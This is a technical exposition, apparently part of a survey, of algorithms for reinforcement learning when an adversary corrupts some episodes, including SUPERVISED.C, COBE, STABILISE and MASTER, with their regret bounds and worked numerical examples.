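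SUPERVISED.C runs about log₂(HT) layers, or 24 for a million episodes of ten steps. From here on, C is the number of corrupted episodes. Each layer estimates the rewards and transition probabilities twice, once from all past episodes (the global estimate) and once from the episodes assigned to that layer (the subsampled estimate). Each estimate has its own bonus. Both bonuses are those of the known-budget version of UCBVI, so they consist of the ordinary bonus and an extra term θH²/N, with different budgets:

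- For the global estimate, θ = 2^ℓ and N counts all visits to the state-action pair.
- For the subsampled estimate, θ = 2 ln(16ℓ²/δ) and N counts only the visits in the layer's own episodes.

For layer 7 and δ = 0.01, the budgets are 128 and 22.5.

Before each episode, the algorithm makes a plan for every layer, from the most robust down to layer 1:

1. The layer receives a set of allowed actions for every state and step, called the active set, from the layer above. The most robust layer may use all actions.
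2. Working backwards from the last step, the layer computes an upper and a lower bound for every action by value iteration. Each estimate gives one upper bound, and the layer uses the smaller of the two, or H if that is smaller still. For the lower bound it uses the larger of the two, or 0 if both are negative.
3. Its policy is to take the active action with the highest upper bound.
4. It passes down the active actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound among them.

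The episode itself then goes as follows:

5. Layer 1 starts in control. At every step, including the first, control moves from the current layer ℓ to a more robust layer n with probability 2^−(n−ℓ)/(2nH), and otherwise stays where it is. The learner takes the action that the policy of the layer in control prescribes.
6. At the end, the algorithm assigns the whole episode to the layer that was in control at the last step.

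Suppose a layer's lower and upper bounds are 0.7 and 0.9 for waiting, and 0.4 and 0.6 for grabbing. The layers below it can then only wait. If the upper bound for grabbing were 0.75, they could do either. The algorithm recomputes the active sets before every episode, so unlike in the bandit version, an action that a layer has excluded can return later.

The schedule in step 5 resolves the trajectory mismatch. Control can pass to a robust layer at any step, including in states that the learner reached by following a fragile layer. The robust layer then keeps control until the end of the episode with probability at least 1/e, so it collects data with its own optimistic policy in the states that fragile layers visit. In the modified example, a fragile layer occasionally grabs, and a robust layer then chooses the action in Market.

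The schedule also preserves the subsampling, because Lykouris and colleagues show that an episode ends in layer ℓ with probability at most 2^−ℓ for every ℓ above 1. The actual probability is often lower. For example, with two steps per episode, control moves directly from layer 1 to layer 7 with probability 1/1,792 at each step, and about one episode in 800 ends in layer 7, compared with one in 128 in the bandit version.

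Each of the two estimates is better for some pairs. The global estimate has more data, and it is always better when layer 7 makes only 1/128 of the visits to a pair. If the learner has visited such a pair 100,000 times, about 781 of the visits belong to layer 7, and the extra term is 128H²/100,000 = 0.0013H² for the global estimate and 22.5H²/781 = 0.029H² for the subsampled one. The subsampled estimate is better for pairs that layer 7 visits and the other layers avoid. If a pair has only 781 visits, all in layer 7's own episodes, the extra term is 128H²/781 = 0.16H² for the global estimate and still 0.029H² for the subsampled one.

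In the proof, the global estimates limit how often fragile layers can choose bad actions. The subsampled estimates are needed for the layers that are more robust than necessary. Without them, layer 15 would have to be robust to 32,768 corrupted episodes when there were only 100.

### Where the factor C comes from

Let ℓ* be the first layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C, so ℓ* = 7 for C = 100. The analysis uses the bounds of layer ℓ* to limit the regret of the layers below it, whose own bounds may be wrong. For the layers above ℓ*, it can use their own bounds.

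Lykouris and colleagues define a layer's Q-supervisor as its upper bounds Q̄, lower bounds Q̲, active sets and optimistic policy. A Q-supervisor is confidence-admissible if every Q*_h(s, a) lies between the two bounds and every optimal action is in the active set. With high probability, the Q-supervisors of layer ℓ* and all layers above it are confidence-admissible. They prove this by induction from the most robust layer down, and within each layer from the last step back. The most robust layer starts with all actions, including the optimal ones. If a layer's bounds are valid, an optimal action's upper bound is at least its true value, which is at least any other action's true value and so at least that action's lower bound. The layer therefore passes the optimal action down.

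Because the active sets are nested, a layer below ℓ* can only take actions that layer ℓ* considers plausible. It need not take the one with the highest upper bound, however, so the regret proof for UCBVI does not apply directly. That proof adds up the Bellman errors

B̄_h(s, a) = Q̄_h(s, a) − r(s, a) − Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) · V̄_{h+1}(s').

A Bellman error measures how much the upper bound at one step exceeds the value implied by the upper bounds at the next step. For the optimistic policy, the regret of an episode is at most the expected sum of the Bellman errors along its path, and the bonuses limit the size of each error.

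Suppose now that the optimistic action in some state is a⁺ and the learner takes another plausible action a. By the definition of plausible, Q̄(a) is at least Q̲(a⁺), so

Q̄(a⁺) − Q̄(a) ≤ Q̄(a⁺) − Q̲(a⁺).

The upper bound of the learner's chosen action is therefore below that of a⁺ by at most the width of the interval for a⁺. In the example above, where the upper bounds are 0.9 for waiting and 0.75 for grabbing, the difference is 0.15 and the interval for waiting has a width of 0.2. This width depends on how much layer ℓ* has learned about everything that could follow a⁺. It is at most the expected sum of B̄ − B̲ over an imaginary continuation in which the learner follows the optimistic policy from that step to the end, where B̲ is the Bellman error of the lower bounds.

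Adding this up over the steps gives the bound of Lykouris and colleagues for any policy π that takes only plausible actions:

V* − V^π ≤ Σ_h E_π[ B̄_h ] + Σ_h E_{π, then optimistic from step h}[ Σ_{τ ≥ h} (B̄_τ − B̲_τ) ].

The expectations are over the states and actions on the path. The double sum is a problem because it concerns paths that the learner may never take, and bonuses shrink only for pairs that the learner visits. In the combination lock, for instance, the imaginary path can go straight to the reward, while the uniform learner reaches it with probability A^−H.

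The proof measures this discrepancy with the visitation ratio ρ. For every pair and step, ρ is an upper bound on the probability of being there on an imaginary path divided by the probability of being there in a real episode. For uniform elimination in the lock, ρ can be as large as A^H. The regret of an episode is at most ρ(1 + H) times the expected Bellman errors on the real path, where the errors do shrink.

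The schedule of SUPERVISED.C was designed to keep ρ small, and Lykouris and colleagues derive two bounds from it:

- Among the episodes that end in a layer ℓ above ℓ*, at least a fraction 1/(4eHℓ) were already under that layer's control at any given step h. The ratio is therefore at most 4eHℓ, which is of order H.
- Among the episodes that end in ℓ* or below, at least a fraction 1/(2e · 2^{ℓ*} · Hℓ*) were under the control of ℓ* from step h to the end. The ratio is at most the inverse of this, which is of order CH, up to a logarithm.

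For C = 100 and H = 2, the bounds are about 174 for layer 8 and about 9,700 for layers 1 to 7 together.

Fragile layers control most episodes, and layer ℓ* takes over from them only about once in CH episodes. Its confidence intervals along its own optimistic continuation therefore shrink about CH times more slowly than if the learner always followed that continuation. While these intervals are wide, they don't rule out bad actions, so the fragile layers can keep choosing those actions. The bonuses over a whole run add up to order √(SAT), and the slower shrinking multiplies that sum by C.

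The same ratio also produces a C² term. The global bonus of layer ℓ* contains the extra term 2^{ℓ*}H²/N, and 2^{ℓ*} can be almost 2C. Over the whole run these extra terms add up to order SAC, as they do for the known-budget algorithm. Multiplying this sum by the ratio gives order SAC².

Gupta, Koren and Talwar had already replaced the product with a sum for bandits in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Lykouris and colleagues explain that such results depend on choosing actions at random according to their estimated gaps, which nobody knew how to do in reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues later used a different method to obtain a tabular bound in which C is added, also without knowing C.

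### The general bound and the tabular case

The argument so far never uses the fact that the MDP is tabular. Lykouris and colleagues therefore state their main theorem for any setting in which the bonuses are valid from layer ℓ* upwards. Up to constants, it bounds the regret by

CH + H² · Σ_{ℓ > ℓ*} ℓ · B_ℓ + CH² · log(2C) · B*.

B_ℓ is the expected total of the subsampled bonuses and remaining model errors in the episodes that end in layer ℓ. B* is the corresponding total for the other episodes, computed with the global estimate and bonus of layer ℓ*. CH accounts for the difference between the regret on the actual MDPs and the regret on the nominal MDP.

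To apply the theorem in a new setting, one goes through four steps:

1. Show by the usual i.i.d. argument that estimates from idealised data, like those in the proof for the enlarged bonus, are close to the truth.
2. Work out how far corruption can move the estimates. At most CH outcomes differ in the global data. In the data of a layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C, at most 2H · ln(16ℓ²/δ) differ, with high probability.
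3. Choose bonuses that cover both errors, and check that they are valid for every layer from ℓ* upwards.
4. Add up the bonuses over the whole run, as in the i.i.d. case, and insert the totals in the theorem.

In the tabular case, the estimated probabilities are never negative, so the bonus only needs to cover the error with respect to V*. Estimates from a linear regression can be negative, so the bonus must also cover the error with respect to the algorithm's upper and lower bounds.

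A first pass through the steps gives a leading term with S√A instead of √(SA). Splitting the value function as Azar and colleagues did for UCBVI removes the superfluous √S without any change to the algorithm. In the version of August 2021, Lykouris and colleagues state the resulting worst-case bound as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant, the regret is at most

CH³ · ln²(HT) · √(SA · HT · L) + H⁶A · (S²C · L³ + SC² · ln²(HT)),

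where L = ln(HSA · HT/δ) and C is at least 1. There is also a version for problems with large gaps, in which the leading term is only logarithmic in T.

Leaving out H and the logarithms, the bound is C√(SAT) + SAC(C + S). For an MDP with ten states, five actions and a million episodes, this gives the following values:

| C | C√(SAT) | SAC(C + S) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,070 | 550 | 7,620 |
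| 2 | 14,140 | 1,200 | 15,340 |
| 10 | 70,700 | 10,000 | 80,700 |
| 100 | 707,000 | 550,000 | 1,257,000 |

No learner can lose more than a million in these units, so the layered bound is trivial once C exceeds 84. UCBVI with a fixed budget of 141 has a bound of about 14,600, which is already smaller than the layered bound at C = 2, so the layers are worthwhile mainly in problems with large gaps.

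The powers of H and the logarithms make the guarantee much weaker still. With H = 10, C = 1, δ = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the full bound drops below HT, the most a learner could lose, only after about 4 · 10¹⁴ episodes. Lykouris and colleagues did not try to optimise the dependence on H, and they believe their technique inherently adds only one factor of H compared with the best i.i.d. algorithms. So the bound may be a poor guide to how the algorithm would perform, but it was the first to show that regret can grow more slowly than T when some of the transitions are adversarial and the learner observes only its own trajectories.

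### What the base algorithm must provide

SUPERVISED.C handles both tabular and linear MDPs with one construction and one theorem, but it does not accept every base algorithm with low regret. The base algorithm must have bonuses that can be enlarged, compute its upper bounds by value iteration on an estimated model, and allow matching lower bounds to be added. Each layer must also combine estimates from two data sets, keep to a set of actions chosen anew for each state before every episode, and be able to take over in the middle of an episode. A program that only takes in data and returns a policy cannot be adapted in these ways. Q-learning with bonuses, which Lykouris and colleagues mention as an alternative to optimistic value iteration, would also need a new analysis because it updates its values directly and keeps no estimated model.

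Subsampling alone has weaker requirements. For example, *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) uses it for bandits with infinitely many arms, where similar arms have similar average rewards. Its layers eliminate whole regions of arms instead of single arms, and a layer that tolerates more than the true C again receives corruption of order at most ln(T/δ). The confidence intervals must also be wider, because the pulled arm's average reward may differ from those of other arms in its region.

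## Choosing among guesses of the corruption level by comparing rewards

SUPERVISED.C needs access to the internals of its base algorithm, because its layers limit one another's actions in every state. Wei and colleagues found that comparing the layers' rewards is enough. Their algorithm, COBE (corruption-robustness through balancing and elimination), runs several copies of a known-budget algorithm, each with a different guess at the corruption level, and discards the smallest guess when a copy with a larger guess earns clearly more. In tabular MDPs its regret is of order √T + C^a, without being given C^a, the sum of the per-episode corruption magnitudes.

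Detecting that a copy's guess is too low requires data from another copy. In the two-step example, a misled copy earns 0.5 per episode by grabbing, and its own data make waiting look worse. The mistake shows only when compared with a copy that has cleaner data, waits, and earns 0.8.

### What the base algorithm must guarantee

COBE accepts any known-budget algorithm whose regret after t episodes, while the corruption stays within the budget θ, is with high probability at most

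R(t, θ) = √(b₁t) + b₂θ + b₃.

The constants b₁, b₂ and b₃ are at least 1 and contain the numbers of states and actions, the episode length and logarithmic factors. Rewards are again divided by H, so the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The version of UCBVI with the enlarged bonus qualifies, with b₁ = b₂ = SA and b₃ = S²A up to powers of H and logarithms.

The guarantee has to hold at every t, not only at the end, because COBE may stop a copy at any time. COBE also needs the numerical values of the three constants, which appear in both its first guess and its test. Using COBE therefore doesn't require knowing the algorithm's code, but it does require a proven bound with explicit constants. If that bound is loose, the test will be loose too.

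### Copies that differ in how often they play

The main component of COBE is a procedure called BASIC. It runs copies numbered k, k + 1, …, k_max, where copy i guesses that the total corruption is at most 2^i. The largest guess, 2^k_max, covers the most corruption that is possible in T episodes. Before each episode, BASIC draws copy i with probability α_i and lets it choose the policy for the whole episode. Only that copy learns from the outcome. The probabilities are

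α_i = 2^{k−i−1} for i > k,

and copy k gets the rest, slightly more than one half.

Since copy i plays only a fraction α_i of the episodes, it receives only about α_i · C^a of the corruption. Its budget can therefore be much smaller than its guess:

θ_i = 1.25 · α_i · 2^i + 21 · c_max · ln(T/δ),

where c_max is the largest possible corruption of a single episode. The factor 1.25 and the logarithmic term cover the chance that a copy draws more than its share. As with the layers, this works only if the adversary is weak and cannot see the draw in advance.

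Take T = 10⁶ episodes, C^a = 20,000 and δ = 0.01, and set b₁, b₂, b₃ and c_max to 1. COBE's first guess is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024, for reasons that the regret bound will make clear, and the smallest guess that is high enough is 2¹⁵ = 32,768. This is how the first run of BASIC looks if it lasts for all million episodes:

| Copy | Guess | Probability | Episodes | Corruption received, on average | Guaranteed regret if the guess is right |
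|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | just over 1/2 | 500,488 | 10,010 | 1,736 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1/4 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 1,528 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1/8 | 125,000 | 2,500 | 1,381 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1/16 | 62,500 | 1,250 | 1,278 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1/32 | 31,250 | 625 | 1,205 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1/64 | 15,625 | 312 | 1,153 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1/2,048 | 488 | 10 | 1,050 |

Every copy has a budget of 1,027, so the table omits it. The product α_i · 2^i is 512 for every copy (512.5 for copy 10), so the different guesses affect only how often each copy plays. Copy 15 is more robust than copy 10 because it receives 312 units of corruption instead of 10,010, not because it explores more cautiously.

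The last column is nearly constant by design. Wei and colleagues follow regret balancing, a principle that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan proposed in 2020 for choosing among several learning algorithms. It allots episodes so that the algorithms' guaranteed regrets stay about equal. Running all of them then leads to little more regret than running the best one, apart from a factor for the number of algorithms. If the corruption is at most 1,024 and all guesses are right, the guaranteed regrets of the eleven copies add up to about 13,700. A single copy given this limit in advance would have a guaranteed regret of about 2,000.

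Earlier versions of regret balancing choose the next algorithm deterministically, for instance by picking the one with the least regret so far. According to Wei and colleagues, such methods must use a regret bound that includes the full corruption budget. An adversary who can predict when copy 15 will play could direct all 20,000 units of corruption at that copy. Copy 15 plays only one episode in 64, so scaling its regret up to all episodes would multiply the 20,000 by 64, to 1.28 million. Random selection prevents this because the adversary cannot predict which copy will play next.

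### The test

Let G_i be the total reward that copy i has earned up to episode t, and N_i the number of episodes it has played. Dividing G_i by α_i estimates what the copy would have earned if it had played all t episodes. For copy 15, this multiplies the total reward by 64. This method is called importance weighting, and it allows us to compare copies that have played very different numbers of episodes.

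After every episode, BASIC looks at all pairs of copies i < j. With λ = ln(T/δ), it stops if for any pair

G_i/α_i + R(N_i, θ_i)/α_i < G_j/α_j − 8 · [ √(tλ/α_j) + (λ + θ_j)/α_j ].

So it stops when copy i's reward, plus the most regret its guarantee allows, is less than copy j's reward by more than chance and corruption could explain.

COBE then removes the smallest guess, increases k by 1 and restarts BASIC with new copies that have no data. It removes the smallest guess even if the failure involved copies 12 and 14, because a failed test proves only that the corruption has exceeded 2^k. In the second run of the example, the correct copy 15 has probability 1/32 instead of 1/64, and all budgets rise to about 1,667.

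### Why a correct guess survives

Suppose the corruption up to episode t is at most 2^k, so all guesses are right. Let G* be the total reward the best policy would have earned in the same t episodes, including any corrupted ones. The proof shows that with high probability, the weighted reward of every copy is close to G*.

No copy can be far below G*. The episodes of copy i are a random sample of all episodes, so the best policy's reward on this sample, divided by α_i, differs from G* by at most 2√(tλ/α_i) + λ/α_i. On the same sample, the copy falls short of the best policy by at most R(N_i, θ_i), because the corruption it has received is within its budget. Therefore

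G_i/α_i ≥ G* − R(N_i, θ_i)/α_i − 2√(tλ/α_i) − λ/α_i.

No copy can be far above G* either. In the nominal MDP no policy has a higher value than the best one. In a corrupted episode the adversary can raise the value of the copy's policy by at most c_t and lower that of the best policy by at most c_t. Over the episodes of copy j this comes to at most 2θ_j, and with the random fluctuations,

G_j/α_j ≤ G* + 5√(tλ/α_j) + (7λ + 2θ_j)/α_j.

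Since copy i plays at least as often as copy j, the two inequalities together imply that the test cannot fail. The constants needed are 7 for the square root, 8 for λ and 2 for θ_j, and the test uses 8 for all three.

### Why a wrong guess cannot lose much, and where the sum comes from

Now suppose that copy 10 has received ten times more corruption than its budget allows and has stopped choosing the best action. Its own guarantee is void, but copy 15 still has a valid one, so the weighted reward of copy 15 is close to G*. As long as the test does not fail, copy 10 is not far below copy 15, and hence not far below G*. This limits its regret to

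R(N₁₀, θ₁₀) + α₁₀ · (the slack in the test and the weighted regret of copy 15).

The same argument applies to copies 11 to 14. Because the probabilities add up to at most 1, the total regret of all misled copies contains the expression in brackets at most once. Let i* be the number of the correct copy. Up to constants and logarithms, and with b₁, b₂, b₃ and c_max equal to 1, the regret of a run of BASIC is then at most

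√T + 2^k + √(T/α_{i*}) + θ_{i*}/α_{i*}.

The last term is of order C^a. The budget is about α_{i*} · 2^{i*}, so dividing it by α_{i*} gives back the guess 2^{i*}, which is less than twice the true corruption. (The logarithmic part of the budget also grows when divided by α_{i*}, but up to logarithms it too stays below the order of 2^{i*}.)

COBE's first guess, 2^k, must be about √T to keep the term √(T/α_{i*}) small. Then α_{i*} is about √T/(2 · 2^{i*}), so the term is about √(2 · √T · 2^{i*}). Up to a constant, this is the geometric mean of √T and C^a, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. In the example, the term is √(64 · 10⁶) = 8,000. If the guesses started at 1 and the probabilities followed the same rule, copy 15 would play one episode in 65,536 and the term would be 256,000. SUPERVISED.C has a similar problem because its layers start from the smallest corruption levels.

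Starting at √T does not worsen a bound that already contains √T, but it rules out logarithmic regret in problems with large gaps. Wei and colleagues recover part of this loss with an extended version, G-COBE. In general, the first guess is (√(b₁T) + b₂c_max + b₃)/b₂, rounded up to a power of two. For the MDP with ten states and five actions, leaving out H and the logarithms, this is 152, rounded up to 256. That is close to 141, the fixed budget at which UCBVI's extra bonus adds as much regret as learning itself.

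With high probability, k never rises above i*, because at that point all guesses are right and the test no longer fails. The example has at most six runs, with k from 10 to 15. Adding them up costs only a logarithmic factor, and the final bound for COBE is, up to logarithms,

√(b₁T) + b₂(C^a + c_max) + b₃.

Apart from the logarithms and c_max, this is the base algorithm's guarantee with θ = C^a. For tabular MDPs, ignoring H, the bound is √(SAT) + SA · C^a + S²A. It shows that C need not multiply √T when the learner doesn't know C, which Lykouris and colleagues had left as an open question.

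COBE also accepts base algorithms whose guarantee uses the root-mean-square measure C^r, as is common for linear problems. Random selection preserves C^r less well, so the budgets include an additional term of 8c_max√(α_iTλ), and the regret bound increases by b₂c_max√T. The bound is still of order √T + C^r.

### The slack at a million episodes

The bound of order √T + C^a suggests a regret of about 21,000 in the example. The actual constants are much less favourable. At t = 10⁶, with λ = ln(10⁸) = 18.4, the test of copy 10 against copy 15 has the following slack:

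- the fluctuation term, 8√(10⁶ · 18.4 · 64), is about 275,000
- the term with the budget, 8 · (18.4 + 1,027) · 64, is about 535,000
- the weighted regret of copy 10, 1,736 divided by its probability, is about 3,500

The result is 813,000, while no learner can earn more than a million. Copy 10 could earn 0.8 less per episode than copy 15 and still pass the test. Even if copy 15 earned 1 in every episode and copy 10 earned nothing, copy 10 would fail the test only after about 780,000 episodes.

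Copy 14 gives a somewhat better comparison. Its guess of 16,384 is too low, but it receives only about 625 units of corruption, which its budget of 1,027 covers. Suppose an adversary acts early and makes copies 10 to 13 settle on the worse of the two arms, whose average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. After a million episodes, the weighted rewards of copies 14 and 10 differ by about 300,000. This is less than the slack against copy 14, which is about 465,000, so the test never fails. COBE loses about 281,000, compared with 300,000 for an unprotected learner.

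More episodes help if the corruption does not grow with them. The table shows the slack between the smallest guess and the correct one at the end of the first run, with C^a still at 20,000.

| T | First guess | Probability of copy 15 | Slack | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,024 | 1/64 | 813,000 | 81% |
| 10⁷ | 4,096 | 1/16 | 857,000 | 8.6% |
| 10⁸ | 16,384 | 1/4 | 1,147,000 | 1.1% |

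With ten million episodes, the same attack on the two arms would trigger a failure of the test after about a million episodes. COBE would have lost about 230,000 in reward by then, whereas an unprotected learner would lose three million. But longer runs help less if the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the episodes. The slack's budget term is at least 10 · 2^{i*}, or ten times the corruption, so with 2% corruption the slack never falls below 20% of the maximum reward.

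Setting the constants to 1 also makes the result look better than it is. For the MDP with ten states and five actions, again without H and the logarithms, the slack at a million episodes is about 1.77 million, so the test against the correct copy is useless. However, the constants in the test are larger than they need to be. With the 7, 8 and 2 from the proof instead of three 8s, the slack in the example falls from 813,000 to about 385,000. Using COBE on a realistic number of episodes would probably require tightening the test further, by simulation or a finer analysis, which would risk discarding correct guesses.

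### When the rewards are adversarial in every episode

COBE's test relies on the fact that no policy beats the best policy in an uncorrupted episode. This no longer holds if an adversary can choose the rewards freely in every episode, as in the adversarial MDPs of the older literature. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 in the first half of the episodes and 0 afterwards, while another does the reverse. Every policy that sticks to one action collects half of the maximum total reward. If one copy also collects half, it has zero regret, but another copy that happens to switch actions at the right time gets twice as much. The test could then fail although both guesses are right.

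Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, therefore replaced the test with a master algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards the copies that do better. They count only the corruption of the transitions, C^P, on the scale of Chen and colleagues, where a completely rewritten episode counts for at most 2H. Their regret against the best fixed policy on the MDPs that actually occur is of order √T + C^P, however much the rewards change. COBE's bound would count every changed reward as corruption, so it could be vacuous even with clean transitions. Converting their regret to regret on the nominal MDP adds at most the total corruption of rewards and transitions, up to factors of H, so their result also implies a bound of the same form as COBE's.

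The master algorithm is a variant of Corral, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2017. It treats the copies as arms of an adversarial bandit. The difficulty is that a copy does badly at first, loses probability, then receives too little data to improve, and so continues to do badly. Corral can compensate for this only if the copy's regret grows in a controlled way as its probability falls. If w is the lowest probability the copy has had so far, Jin and colleagues require a regret of at most

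√(b₁T/w) + b₂/w + b₃C^P

and call such an algorithm stable. The corruption term does not contain 1/w. Earlier work had to check stability, or establish it by modifying the algorithm, in each case separately. Jin and colleagues show that any known-budget algorithm can be made stable from the outside, by a procedure called STABILISE:

1. It starts about log₂ T instances of the algorithm. Instance j is responsible for the episodes in which the probability w_t lies between 2^{−j−1} and 2^{−j}.
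2. In each episode, the responsible instance chooses the policy. The environment's feedback arrives with probability w_t.
3. If it arrives, STABILISE passes it on with probability 2^{−j−1}/w_t and otherwise throws it away.

For w_t = 0.1, instance 3 is responsible because 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8. STABILISE passes the feedback on with probability 0.625, so the instance learns from the episode with probability 0.1 · 0.625 = 1/16. If w_t changes to 0.07, instance 3 is still responsible and STABILISE passes the feedback on with a higher probability, which keeps the overall probability at 1/16. Each instance therefore receives a random sample at a constant rate, and its original guarantee applies to this sample without any change to the algorithm.

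The budgets shrink as in BASIC, with instance j having a budget of 2^{−j+1}C^P + 16H ln T. With C^P = 20,000, H = 2 and a million episodes, instance 3 receives at most about 1,250 units of corruption on average and has a budget of about 5,440. Scaling its regret up by a factor of 16 turns the first part of the budget, 5,000, into 80,000, which is 4C^P. The first part becomes 4C^P for every other instance too, so 1/w does not multiply the corruption.

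The upper layer runs one copy of the stable algorithm for each guess 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about T. In each episode it draws one copy and estimates that copy's loss by importance weighting. Whenever a copy's probability w reaches a new low, the upper layer gives it a bonus equal to the increase in √(b₁T/w) + b₂/w. Apart from the starting value, these bonuses add up to the extra regret caused by the copy's low probability. The two cancel in the proof, leaving a regret of order √(b₁T) + b₂ + b₃C^P, up to logarithms. For a million episodes, this construction needs about 400 instances of the base algorithm, compared with eleven in the first run of COBE, although only one acts in each episode. Its guarantee holds only for the expected regret, whereas COBE's holds with high probability.

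### The part that remains manual

Both reductions start from a known-budget algorithm, and converting each i.i.d. algorithm into one still takes a new bonus and a new proof. This step was short for UCBVI, but Jin and colleagues needed much more work for their own base algorithm, which estimates the loss of an action by dividing the observed loss by an upper bound u on the probability of reaching that state and action. They enlarged the confidence intervals for the transitions by a term of order C^P/N, much as in robust UCBVI, but this was not enough. In a corrupted episode, the true probability can be far above u, and the resulting error is as large as that episode's corruption divided by u. A bonus of this size would correct the error, but the learner knows only the total corruption, not the amount in each episode.

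Their solution is to give the largest bonus that could be needed, 4H/u, but only a limited number of times. For each state, they sort the values of u into bins between successive powers of 1/2. They stop the bonus for a bin after C^P/(2H) episodes, because the adversary cannot fully corrupt more episodes than that. They also had to change the function that keeps the learner's policy from changing too fast. The regret of this known-budget algorithm contains a term of order H · S⁴A · C^P. With ten states, five actions and H = 2, each unit of corruption adds about 100,000 to the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. Twenty units, enough to rewrite five episodes completely, add two million, which is the most a learner can lose in a million episodes.

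### Treating corruption as change

The MASTER reduction in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) does accept ordinary i.i.d. algorithms. It was designed for environments that drift or switch. The base algorithm must produce an optimistic estimate of the optimal value before each episode. In a stationary environment, the estimates must be at least the optimal value, and their average may exceed the average reward by at most ρ(t), typically of order 1/√t. If the environment changes by no more than ρ(t) in total, both bounds may loosen by the amount of the change. Wei and Luo know of no algorithm based on upper confidence bounds that fails this requirement. For tabular MDPs they use Q-learning with bonuses, which SUPERVISED.C could not use without a new analysis.

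MASTER restarts when it detects a large change, so it does not need to be robust to one. It divides time into blocks and, in each, starts copies of many durations at random moments. In a block of 2²⁰ episodes with ρ(t) = 1/√t, there are 1,024 slots for copies that last 1,024 episodes, and MASTER fills each slot with probability 1/32. The copy with the shortest duration always plays, while the longer ones pause. Short copies begin with fresh data and can quickly reveal a large change, while longer ones find smaller changes. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns much more than an earlier optimistic estimate, or if the rewards in the block are far below the estimates.

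Its dynamic regret is of order

min{ √(LT), Δ^{1/3}T^{2/3} + √T },

where L is the number of stretches without change and Δ is the sum of the changes from each episode to the next. Since each corrupted episode amounts to two changes, Δ is at most about 2C^a. As Wei and colleagues point out, this gives only √T + C^{1/3}T^{2/3} for the corruption problem. With 20,000 units of corruption in a million episodes, the second term is about 271,000. For 20,000 isolated, fully corrupted episodes, √(LT) is about 200,000. Both are far above the 21,000 for √T + C, ignoring constants in all cases.

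The exponents come from balancing two sources of regret. A learner that starts afresh every ℓ episodes incurs regret of about √ℓ from learning each time, or T/√ℓ in total. Within each stretch, old data mislead it by up to the amount of change in that stretch, which adds at most ℓΔ over the whole run. The sum is smallest when ℓ is about (T/Δ)^{2/3}, which gives a total of order Δ^{1/3}T^{2/3}. For T = 10⁶ and Δ = 20,000, the learner would restart about every 14 episodes. Restarting this often makes sense if the environment never returns to its earlier state, but after a corrupted episode it does return, so the learner has discarded data that were still valid. Better algorithms for changing environments would not remove this loss, because the bound is already optimal for that problem, even when L and Δ are known.

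The loss depends on how the corruption is spread over time. If the adversary uses one fixed alternative MDP for 20,000 consecutive episodes, L is 3 and √(LT) is only about 1,700. Converting dynamic regret back to regret on the nominal MDP adds a term of order C, and the result is as good as COBE's. Wei and Luo note that for small gaps even √(LT) improves on the C√T of Lykouris and colleagues.

MASTER's tests have even more slack than COBE's. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) worked out the thresholds with all constants. To detect that a copy lasting for all T episodes has earned too much, MASTER needs an average difference of at least 54 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ)/√T. This is about 20.8 for a million episodes and δ = 0.01, but the difference cannot exceed 1. They proved that neither of the two tests can trigger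 a restart unless T is at least 1.24 billion, and that the regret bound is larger than T up to about 4 · 10¹⁴. With the functions that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, even a two-armed bandit requires 143 billion rounds. Below these horizons, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' simulations of bandits with occasional switches, methods with standard statistical tests for change consistently did better than MASTER.

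## Keeping logarithmic regret when the best policy is clearly better

COBE's regret guarantee is of order √T at best, even without corruption. This is much weaker than what is achievable when the gap between the best policy and the others is large. For example, with two arms whose mean rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the ordinary upper-confidence rule has a regret of about 92 after a million rounds and about 138 after a billion, while √T grows from 1,000 to about 31,600.

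The loss grows so slowly because the learner soon stops choosing the worse arm, and the same happens in an MDP. In the two-step example, grabbing has a gap of 0.3, so UCBVI grabs only while the bonus can make up for that difference. After N grabs the bonus is of order H√(ln T)/√N, which falls below the gap once N exceeds roughly H² ln T/gap². Each grab adds the gap to the loss, so the total loss is about H² ln T/gap. If the gap is smaller than about 1/√T, this exceeds the usual √T bound, which then applies instead.

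Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-asymptotic gap-dependent regret bounds for tabular MDPs*, proved such logarithmic bounds for a class of optimistic value iteration algorithms. Enlarging the bonus preserves them. According to Wei and colleagues, robust UCBVI with a budget θ of at least C has regret of order min(GapComplexity, √(SAT)) + S²A + SAθ, up to powers of H and logarithms, where GapComplexity is a sum of inverse gaps. A learner that knows C can therefore have logarithmic regret plus an additive term for corruption, but this is harder to achieve when C is unknown.

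### Two ways to measure the gap

The gap of an action a in state s at step h is V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a), the loss from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. Let gap(s, a) be the smallest such loss over all steps, and gap_min the smallest one that is not zero. Lykouris and colleagues define

GapComplexity = Σ H/gap(s, a) + H² · (number of optimal pairs)/gap_min,

where the sum runs over the pairs whose action is never optimal, and a pair counts as optimal if its action is optimal at some step. The second term is there because an action's upper bound includes the upper bounds of the states that follow. An overestimate of a later state can make a bad action look good, even if the learner acts optimally in that later state.

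The policy gap Δ is instead the difference in value between the best policy and the second best. It is never larger than gap_min and can be far smaller, because a policy that deviates from the best one in a single state, at a single step, loses only the gap there multiplied by the probability of reaching that state.

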